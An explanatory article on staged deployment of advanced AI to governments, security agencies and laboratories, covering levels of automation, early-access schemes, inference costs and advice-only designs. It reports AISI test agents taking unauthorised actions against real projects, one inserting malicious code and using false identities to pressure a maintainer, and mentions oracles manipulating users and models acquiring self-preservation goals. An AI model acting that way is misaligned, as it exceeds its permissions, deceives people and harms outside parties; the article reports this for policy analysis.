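# Staged deployment of advanced AI in government, security and science, and which functions to delegate

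## Advice, delegation and stages of deployment

Staged deployment means introducing an AI system in steps, where the users, tasks or powers allowed at each step depend on the results of the previous one. Medicines reach the public similarly, through trials that widen as results come in. The usual proposal for advanced AI is to place the most capable systems first in a few institutions where good judgement matters most, such as the offices of heads of government, security agencies and research laboratories, and to have the systems advise while people decide. Critics disagree about who should get the systems first, whether the advisory arrangement should ever end, and which decisions a machine may take.

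The systems are mostly large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, and the agents that developers build on them. An agent plans and uses tools to act over many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. The vocabulary for dividing work between such systems and people is much older and comes mostly from engineers who studied submarines, aircraft and control rooms.

### Three separate questions

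Discussions of staged deployment often conflate three questions: who gets a system first, what it may do there, and who is accountable for the result. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, a security agency could be the only user of a new model and still let it cut network connections without anyone's approval, while a model open to the public could be limited to producing text.

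Early access means that chosen institutions may use a model before others can, so it concerns only who goes first. The argument that a model is too dangerous for general release is about access, and it does not settle how much power the few early users should give the model.

What the system may do is a matter of advice or delegation. In an advisory role the AI analyses or recommends, and a person with authority makes the decision. Delegation means letting the AI's output take effect without a person deciding the individual case. Suppose an official approves a rule that suspends any account after fifty failed logins, and software applies it. That is delegation: a person chose the rule, but nobody decides whether this particular account should close. (Statutes and courts have their own tests of what counts as a decision.)

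*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), treats delegation as more than dividing up work, because it transfers authority and responsibility, along with accountability for outcomes. The paper also separates tasks by whether their effects can be undone. Unlike drafting an email, sending one outside the organisation is irreversible, so adding just the permission to send can let a drafting aid act in the institution's name.

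Who answers for the result depends partly on law. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) explains that in the United Kingdom, only a minister or the minister's departmental staff may exercise a power that a statute gives the minister, unless the legislation allows delegation to others. The decision-maker also may not "fetter" the discretion, for instance by following a policy without considering the case at hand. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaches these principles. A department could therefore call a tool advisory and keep a minister's name on every letter, yet still have delegated unlawfully if its staff had fallen into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it fails to flag. This reading is based on general principles rather than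 decided cases. In the six other countries they surveyed, automation bias had not yet become a major legal concern.

### The ladder from advice to action

The best-known scale of automation comes from undersea work. In the 1970s human divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do their work unaided. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed ways for an operator at the surface and a computer to share control of an underwater vehicle and its mechanical arms. In one experimental system of the period, for example, the operator taught an arm to unscrew a nut. The arm turned the nut, pulled on it and measured the resistance. It repeated these steps as long as the force exceeded a set level, which meant the nut was still on its thread, and then returned control to the operator.

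Sheridan and Verplank laid out the possible arrangements as ten levels. Their own table ran to three pages, and later writers mostly use a condensed version:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person does the whole job |
| 2 | Sets out the full range of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
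| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer's own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person |

Levels 2 to 5 are forms of advice, although at level 5 the computer also does the work that follows. Delegation starts at level 6.

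A single ladder, however, moves a whole job up or down at once, while most jobs combine several kinds of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each stage. Parasuraman and colleagues offered the model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

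### Example: an attack on a government network

At three in the morning, an administrator's account at a ministry logs in from an unfamiliar address and begins to copy a personnel database. This scenario is realistic, because The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department.

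*Gathering.* Software records every login and file transfer on several thousand machines. No team of people could do this by hand.

*Analysing.* A model compares the night's traffic with the usual pattern, links the login to a suspicious email from two days before, and reports a probable intrusion.

*Choosing.* The ministry could watch the intruder to learn more, suspend the account, isolate the database, or disconnect the whole building from the internet. The last option would also stop the ministry from making payments.

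*Acting.* The chosen measure takes effect: passwords change, connections close.

Three ministries could divide this work quite differently.

| Stage | Warning service | Automatic response | Execution tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Automatic | Automatic | Analysts collect the records |
| Analysing | Automatic | Automatic | Analysts interpret them |
| Choosing | Duty officer | Automatic, within set limits | Duty officer |
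| Acting | Engineers, by hand | Automatic | Automatic |

The warning service fully automates the first two stages and plays no part in the last two. The execution tool, by contrast, automates the last stage, resetting four thousand passwords without further help once the officer has made the choice. Whether "the AI is in charge" of network defence is therefore too coarse a question for either ministry, because the degree of automation varies by stage.

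The warning service counts as advisory, but it has a large influence because the duty officer chooses a response only when the software raises an alarm. If the analysis misses an intrusion, nobody makes a choice. An institution that wants people to decide therefore has to check the earlier stages as well as the decision itself.

For agents, which can move from analysis to action within seconds, permissions set the boundaries between stages. In an example from Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an agent is allowed to inspect a project's code but not to contact its maintainers. A purchasing agent might be allowed to compare offers but not to place orders. The technical account it uses may allow both, in which case the limit exists only in the agent's instructions.

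### Human in the loop and human on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The boundary is between levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale. If the person does not respond, a level 5 system does not act, while a level 6 system acts once the time for a veto runs out.

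In the ministry, a system with an officer in the loop would need the officer's approval before suspending the administrator's account, and the intruder would keep copying files until the officer woke up. With the officer on the loop, the system would suspend the account at once and the officer could restore it in the morning. That may be a good tradeoff for one account, but it is a worse one for disconnecting the building, because restoring the connection does not undo a night of missed payments.

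A person on the loop also needs information, time and a working way to stop the system. At levels 8 and 9 the person may not learn of an action at all, so "on the loop" means little there. Attention is another limit. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described jobs in which automation had left operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Tomašev and colleagues raise the same difficulty for agents, asking how many one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. A person supervising two hundred agents has the same formal role as a person supervising one, but no realistic chance of reading what they all do.

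### Stages inside an institution and stages of release

In a staged deployment, an institution changes a system's tasks, users or powers as evidence comes in. A tax office might first run a model alongside its inspectors and compare their results, without showing the model's results to anyone who decides cases. If the model does well, the office might show inspectors its recommendations. Later the office might let the model settle small refunds by itself, while an inspector reviews a sample. The model can stay the same throughout, and the office can withdraw a power if a step goes badly.

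Staged public release is a different practice from staged deployment, despite the similar name. The standard example is GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. In February 2019 its developer, OpenAI, published only the smallest of four versions, citing the risk that people would use the larger ones to produce misleading news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August. In November it released the full model, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

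Each of those steps made a stronger model available to anyone for any purpose, and OpenAI could not recall a version once people had downloaded it. OpenAI's stages controlled who had access to the model, whereas a ministry's stages can control what powers a model has without changing who has access. The two practices can also overlap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, obtains some of them before launch, and its findings can affect decisions about both release and use.

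### Executive, security and scientific roles

Executive roles cover the work of heads of government, ministers and the officials who act for them. Some of this work consists of rare, important choices, such as a budget, a treaty or the response to an epidemic, where an AI might assemble evidence, test options or draft a paper. The rest consists of many individual decisions that departments make under statutory powers, in areas such as immigration, social security and policing. Australia's Robodebt scheme automated one of these routine decisions, using an algorithm that averaged welfare recipients' incomes to calculate debts they supposedly owed. Courts found the scheme unlawful, and the government paid compensation. Zerilli and colleagues treat it as the clearest international example of how not to automate a public function.

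Security roles range from intelligence analysis and network defence to military command and the use of weapons. Secrecy limits who can check the work, and an opponent may try to deceive the system. The need for speed encourages automation, but designers can automate the search and leave the final act to a person. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system perormance* (2014) reports an experiment on such a split. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target while the pilot controlled weapon release. Tracking error was higher under manual control than under partial or full automation, and pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. This supports leaving the pilot something to do, but the results concern handling and alertness and do not show that the computer picked the right target.

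Scientific roles include reading the literature, proposing hypotheses, designing and running experiments, interpreting data and choosing what to study next. Checking results is often easier than in government, because a proof or a program either works or fails. There is no such test for a choice of research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong. Some laboratory work is also dangerous, so a system that suggests an experiment on a pathogen needs different limits from one that operates the equipment. Scientific roles also include research on AI, where the system may help to build its successor.

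### What agents could do alone in early December 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, publishes the most widely used measure of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability. METR tests each agent on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50% or 80%. The time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long it can safely run unattended. By May 2026 the strongest agents had reached the limit of what these tasks can measure, and METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

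A 50% horizon is also far from what most offices would call reliable. METR's example is an agent based on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR has no horizon for 99% reliability because measuring one would require many more tasks than it has.

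*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, gives new evidence on how well models do work that could speed up AI research. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review. Models kept improving rapidly on tasks where a program can check the answer. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaker results may be more relevant to an adviser to a head of government.

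The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths than METR's chart implies. Part of the gap is expected, because METR describes its tasks as cleaner than real work and found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

AISI's newest result, published on 1 December 2026, shows how far agents can get with a clear goal. Its Zero Energy test simulates the well-defended network of a company that does sensitive research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the agents received an objective, a connected machine and no login credentials for the network. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra ran unattended for a median of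 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra for 15.4 hours. The conditions helped the agents, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders responded, and a router fault gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI nevertheless thinks the models can probably do more than it observed, according to The Jakarta Post.

An agent that can finish a task may not stay within its limits. Eurasia Review reports that in AISI tests in July 2026, agents took unauthorised actions against real online projects and people in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Investigators found no resulting harm. AISI had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards to bring out the agents' full abilities, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for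 products on sale.

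## Giving costly early systems to a few institutions first

If a new AI system is too expensive for general use, it should do the most good where the stakes are highest. A better reading of an intelligence report might keep a country out of a war, while a better answer to a shopping question saves someone a few dollars. A small group of users is also easier to monitor, and faults could be found before millions of people depend on the system. Some of these users write regulations, and they would have direct experience of the technology they regulate.

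Time pressure strengthens this case. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If the last century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led them to take a much riskier course.

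MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers might help significantly, although human thought and institutional timetables would still slow decisions. They want people to start building and testing tools for decision-making advice now, so that these are widely used before research speeds up, and they want governments to remove rules that make advanced AI needlessly hard to use. But they also want access to the most advanced AI to stay open to many parties, within and across countries. Their argument therefore supports early use by governments much more than a long period of exclusive use.

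### Ord's argument about running costs

The philosopher Toby Ord gives an economic reason to expect that only a few users could have the first very capable systems. His essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) compares two ways of using computing power. A developer can use it for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from text. This is a one-off cost, spread over all later use. The developer can also give the trained model more inference compute, the computing power used on each task, so that it reasons for longer. This extra cost recurs with every task.

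Ord wrote in February 2025, after reports that bigger pre-training runs had brought only modest gains. OpenAI had recently shown that its o1 model did better on a difficult mathematics test when it used more inference compute. To put the two kinds of spending on one scale, Ord suggests a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

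An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so using 100 times as much inference compute is an increase of two orders of magnitude. Under the formula, this is equivalent to 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute. The model should perform about as well as one with 10^1.4, or roughly 25, times the pre-training compute. The figure of 0.7 is approximate. Ord cites earlier work in which one order of magnitude of inference compute was often equivalent to between 0.5 and 1 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute, so the answer in this example could be from 10 to 100 times. He also warns against relying too much on such formulas, because the benefit varies by task and, with many techniques, adding compute eventually stops helping.

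When each task needs more compute, fewer copies of a model can run at once. Suppose a company's hardware can run 1,000,000 copies. If each task needs 100 times the compute, the same hardware can run only 10,000, and a copy that would have cost $5 an hour to run costs up to $500.

This matters most for the first systems that can do a job as well as a person. Based on earlier trends, Ord expected such systems to cost much less than human labour. Their owners could have deployed them at once, made large profits and rented more chips to run more copies. If these systems use a lot of inference compute, they might instead cost more than the people they could replace. Safety researchers could then study them, and developers could demonstrate them to world leaders, before the systems transformed society.

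A system needs to be more reliable to advise on a live decision than to be studied or demonstrated. A prime minister can learn what is coming by watching a demonstration, but to use the same system's assessment of a border crisis, they have to know whether the assessment is sound, and the system's price doesn't show that.

The most expensive systems may also help least with the most important decisions. Ord notes that extra inference compute works best on tasks with objectively checkable solutions, such as some mathematics and programming, and that it also tends to help with methodical reasoning and work that takes people a long time. Writing a policy paper requires methodical reasoning and a lot of time, but no test can show whether the paper's recommendation is wise. METR's November results on checkable and uncheckable tasks suggest the same pattern. A research laboratory might therefore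 gain more from an expensive system than a cabinet office would, even if the cabinet office has more at stake.

### Adopting AI early or in a crisis

In *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob, also writing for Forethought, argues that the US federal government is falling behind private companies in its use of AI and that the gap will probably widen. Private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. The Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, which left civilian agencies furthest behind. She blames scarce technical staff, complicated procurement, old computer systems and little reward for officials who try something new. There were some signs of progress, as the number of AI uses disclosed by civilian agencies more than doubled between 2023 and 2024.

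Vaintrob argues that if an agency delays automation, the pressure to automate builds until a crisis or a conspicuous failure forces the agency to adopt AI in a hurry. By then it has little expertise of its own and cuts corners on testing and security. AI development will probably have become concentrated in fewer companies, so the agency will have less bargaining power. The systems on offer will also be more capable and more likely to act on their own, which makes them more dangerous to deploy untested. An agency that starts earlier can test safeguards on weaker systems and train its staff as it goes.

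Vaintrob takes the dangers of haste just as seriously:

- People with control over a government's AI systems could influence how those systems behave, or use them to reach sensitive data.
- Agencies could accept an unreliable system because it is efficient. In a military setting, automated processes could escalate a conflict.
- Other countries could see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own.

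Even a steady pace could backfire if officials get used to the risks and want more automation than they can safely manage. Vaintrob therefore suggests measures that help with both speed and safety: fast-tracking the purchase of systems that have already been vetted, clearly separating low-risk uses from high-risk ones, and testing AI before it is used in high-stakes work. She also suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts whom the government could borrow if the rush comes anyway.

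Much of this preparation does not require the best model. A benefits agency can organize its records, train its staff and fix its purchasing rules while using a model that anyone can buy. It also needs tools for thousands of employees, and a few copies at $500 an hour would not reach most of them. Vaintrob's argument gives government a strong reason to start early but only a weak reason to have the newest system before others do. The exception is work that depends on having the newest system, such as defending a network against attackers who will soon have a similar one.

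### How long scarcity lasts

The opportunity for study that Ord describes lasts only while the system is expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Ord cites a related trend, in which the cost of training a model to GPT-4's level had been falling about fourfold a year.

To illustrate the faster estimate, suppose a system costs $500 an hour when it first appears, and its price then falls while its abilities stay the same.

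| Time since first use | Price falls 5 times a year | Price falls 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $500 an hour | $500 an hour |
| After one year | $100 an hour | $50 an hour |
| After two years | $20 an hour | $5 an hour |

At these rates, the system would cost more than a $150-an-hour professional for only six to nine months. After two years, most or all of the hundredfold increase in cost would be gone. That is enough time for safety researchers to run careful experiments, but it is short for a government that has to write rules, pass a budget and train people. The estimate is also for performance on benchmarks, and the price of useful advice to a minister may fall more slowly.

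Gundlach and colleagues found that, over the same period, running benchmarks on frontier models, the most capable of their time, cost 3 to 18 times more each year. The two findings are compatible because one tracks a fixed level of ability and the other tracks the best available at the time. A ministry that bought the $500 system and kept it would soon have a system any medium-sized company could afford. To stay ahead, it would have to keep moving to newer, costlier systems. So frontier systems could remain scarce for years, even though no particular system stays scarce for long.

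Ord expected money to matter more under these conditions. OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for the version that used the most inference compute. Previously, almost everyone had received the same quality of assistance for about a dollar a day. Wealthy governments and companies could keep buying better answers than other people get, which raises a separate concern about concentrated power.

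Developers can also make an expensive ability cheap to run by training it into a new model. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its initial model suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search procedure ran this model thousands of times to look ahead, which produced better moves but took much more computation. DeepMind then trained the model to predict what the combination of model and search would choose. The new version was a little weaker than that combination but stronger than the old model alone, and DeepMind could repeat the cycle.

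If the same method works for language models, the costly system is only a step towards a cheaper one, and the number of copies rises again. Ord thinks the consequences are less certain in this case and could include a runaway improvement in capabilities. Go has an advantage over policy advice, though, because every game has a clear winner, and the program can use that result to learn which moves were good.

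Open-weight models also limit how long early access can give an institution a lead, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them on their own hardware. Once an open-weight model matches a restricted one, the restricted model's developer no longer controls who has that ability. If open-weight developers are nine months behind, early access gives an institution a lead of at most nine months.

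High inference costs would weaken this effect, as Ord points out, because people who download or steal a model still have to pay to run it. A criminal group with enough hardware to run 1,000 copies of an ordinary model could run only ten copies of one that needs 100 times the compute. Ten copies would be too few to attack thousands of targets at once, but they might be enough to attack one hospital.

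### Early access in 2026

In 2026, AI companies did start giving their most capable models to selected institutions first, but mainly because of the danger of cyberattacks. Most of the known recipients were chosen to defend computer systems.

In April, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This let them look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June Anthropic widened access from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. A week earlier, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, it had said that all its customers would get a Mythos model "in the coming weeks", so the planned head start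 was a matter of months.

OpenAI prepared GPT-6 Astra for a broad release in September but limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Dividing access by function lets ordinary customers and trusted defenders use the same model with different permissions, so the developer doesn't have to choose between withholding the whole model and releasing all of it. This works only if the safeguards reliably block the restricted functions.

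Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and offered it first to cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme. Google vets each organisation, limits use to approved teams and forbids reselling or sharing access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. BOL News reported in *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* that the company plans to use these testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards. Google also claims that early testing uncovered a critical flaw that earlier models had missed in software used by hospitals worldwide. Paying developers and AI Ultra subscribers will get access next, but Google gave no date at launch.

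Argon's announced prices make it hard to explain the restriction by cost. Business Today reports an introductory price of $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output, rising later to $4 and $20. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) The model can produce up to a million tokens of output, so the longest possible answer would cost $10 at first and $20 later, plus the cost of the input. A long task may need many such answers, but even 50 would cost $500 for output at the introductory price, which many businesses could pay.

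Ord expected hardware to limit the number of users, whereas Google limited it by choice. A hardware limit eases as computing becomes cheaper, but a restriction like Google's can remain after prices fall, until the company trusts its safeguards, decides to compete for customers or finds that a rival has released something similar.

These programmes also chose their users by a different standard from the original proposal's. An electricity company gets Mythos because it has software to repair, regardless of how good its leaders' judgement is. The programmes show that developers can vet organisations and widen access in steps, but provide almost no evidence about whether a president or a research director would make better decisions with an early model.

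### The US executive order

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* describes a recent US executive order as giving at least some parts of government privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days. The article presents this as a worry because, it argues, existing checks on military, intelligence and police powers are weak.

The order is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Its full text, in the Federal Register under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), supports Forethought's description with some important limits:

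- Participation is voluntary. The section on access does not authorise any mandatory licensing or approval of new models.
- It applies only to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities.
- The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it.
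- Developers can work with the government to choose those partners.

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 31 March and to the public in June. Agencies could have it from 1 March, a month before the banks and about three months before everyone else. An earlier draft of the order would have allowed agencies access 90 days before the banks. Many AI companies wanted a shorter period because models develop so quickly, according to Gold. The order contains no criteria for choosing the trusted partners, as Mondaq points out, although being chosen could be valuable to a company.

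The order is mainly about security testing and defending computer networks. It also calls for agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Cyber capability alone determines which models qualify, so a model that gives excellent policy advice but cannot hack would fall outside the scheme.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed three days later, comes closer to the idea of giving institutions an AI adviser. It directs national security bodies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The systems they adopt must be reliable, controllable and operate within the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The memorandum therefore covers everyday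 use as well as testing, and it aims for broader access than a trial with a few users.

The administration finished the details of the early-access scheme by the beginning of August but kept them confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", and Google has said that it takes part. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. His title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, despite the order's wording.

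The administration next turned to a separate, voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Six technology companies signed it on 29 September, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. These commitments cover how developers monitor their own models, but not which agencies receive a model early or what the agencies may do with it.

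The Congressional Research Service said the early-access scheme could fall short if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also said that government systems holding sensitive details about many models could attract attackers. Besides seeking voluntary cooperation, the government has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

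Early access also requires staff who can use it, so Vaintrob's point about government capacity applies here too. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report carried by América TeVé. The centre has lost staff and had no permanent director when the report appeared in November. The NSA, which leads on deciding which models the order covers, may be better equipped, but its benchmarking is secret.

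## Keeping AI in an advisory role, as a stage or for good

The American access schemes determine who may use a model early, but not how much power to give it. A cautious approach is to limit the model to giving advice.

Suppose a health minister asks a model whether to close schools during an epidemic. The model recommends closing them, but it has counted many hospital admissions twice. If the model can only advise, the mistake has no effect until the minister signs an order, and an epidemiologist who knows the hospitals may catch it first. The minister also has to defend the order in parliament, so responsibility stays with someone voters can remove. Both benefits shrink if the minister signs whatever the model recommends.

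An advisory period also lets the ministry record what the model recommended, what officials did and how things turned out before it gives the model any power. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of cases. A common statistical rule is that after n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. A tax office that checks 3,000 recommended refunds and finds no errors can therefore put the error rate below about 0.1%. A cabinet that takes 30 major decisions with a model's help can only put it below about 10%, even if every recommendation was right.

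An AI's record of advising a cabinet is weaker evidence for delegation than its record of advising on refunds, because decisions about a treaty and an epidemic have too little in common to count as repeated trials of the same task. When ministers reject the advice, nobody sees what following it would have done. A good advisory record can therefore justify delegating small refunds long before it could justify delegating a decision like declaring war.

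### Oracles, tools and Scientist AI

In the 2012 paper *Thinking Inside the Box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the "oracle", an AI that can only answer questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, partly because it could manipulate people through its answers. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared oracles with "genies", which carry out a command and wait for the next, and "sovereigns", which pursue broad goals without waiting for orders. He also considered putting the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate with each other and comparing their answers as a safeguard.

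Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related proposal in 2012. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected advanced AI to be an agent with goals of its own. Karnofsky's alternative was a "tool" like Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but does not drive the car. A more advanced tool could calculate which action would best serve some purpose, then show the user that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives.

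Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that a driver can see that a route is reasonable, but that users might be unable to check a plan for an entire economy produced by a system far more capable than they are, however clearly the system displayed it. This objection is weaker for current models, whose advice experts can often assess, and it becomes more serious as models improve.

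The most developed recent version is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed in 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. One part of the design generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts keep track of uncertainty, so if two theories fit the data equally well but predict different things, the answer should reflect both.

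Bengio and his colleagues worry that a model trained to imitate or please people may pick up goals, including self-preservation. They want to train Scientist AI only to explain and predict. It could then help researchers, or act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another system's proposed action would cause harm. If the probability were above a set threshold, the guardrail would block the action. Using it this way already delegates decisions to AI, because no person would decide whether to block each action.

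The physicist Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* instead bases limits on AI on three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous and good at its task, but it can only drive. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is extremely capable, but only within one narrow field. Aguirre worries about systems that have high levels of all three, since these could replace people across most kinds of work and become very hard to control. He proposes limits on computing power and strict legal liability for such systems, with lighter rules for the rest.

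Aguirre's proposal is therefore looser in some respects than an advice-only rule, because it allows a narrow system to act without approval. A program that balances an electricity grid could pass his test even if no engineer approved its individual adjustments.

### Competition from agents

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose out to agents. Part of his argument is economic. A person has to read a tool's answer and act on it, and a competitor whose system acts directly avoids that delay.

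The other part is about intelligence. An agent can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and which experiments to try, and it can learn to choose better. If an engineer asks why a power station failed, a pure tool answers from the files it receives, while an agent can first search the maintenance logs, notice a missing reading and run a simulation. So an agent may be more useful even to someone who only wants advice.

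Products have since moved in the direction Branwen predicted. The systems that took over AISI's simulated company network, for example, were agents.

Defenders of tools have several replies. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that developers could automate very advanced work with many separate services, each with a limited task, without building a single agent that pursues long-term goals. Speed also matters much less in some institutions than in others. A cabinet that spends three weeks debating a treaty gains little from instant advice, although a team defending a network might gain a great deal.

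An institution can also let an agent gather and analyse information by itself but require it to stop at a recommendation. This keeps most of the agent's advantage in intelligence, provided its accounts and permissions actually prevent it from going further. It does not remove the economic pressure, because a rival that skips the approval step still moves faster.

To counter that pressure, Aguirre proposes changing the rules under which companies compete. Liability could make a fully autonomous system more expensive than a tool. But a national law does not bind foreign rivals, so a lasting limit on the most capable systems probably needs an agreement between the leading countries.

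### From a permanent limit to a planned exit

Supporters of advice-only AI disagree about whether the limit should ever end. Under a permanent limit, even a model with a perfect record gets no authority to decide. Aguirre's proposal is close to this for general-purpose systems, as it includes no scheduled handover. Under a staged approach, the advisory period is a test, and a system that passes gets more power. Opponents of ever lifting the limit can argue that institutions may gradually let AI make decisions before the test is complete. Supporters of the staged approach can answer that if people keep control for too long, they may do more harm than a trustworthy AI would.

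*AI 2040: Plan A* is a detailed scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, but can slow its arrival. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

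The blogger Scott Alexander contributed some of the writing and describes the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), although the group does not officially endorse his account. The story assumes that American leaders choose wisely while other governments follow their own interests.

In the late 2020s the United States and China each fear that slowing down alone would let the other win. They agree to put AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that all new training stops at first and resumes after long negotiations, under rules that make companies publish their methods and give others access to their models, but not to the parameters.

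Under Plan A, companies are allowed to train more capable models from the early 2030s, up to a ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. People everywhere can use the resulting models, whereas early-access schemes limit who may use a model. Kokotajlo wants broad access because he fears that a few chief executives, or one president, could otherwise control a vast workforce of AIs.

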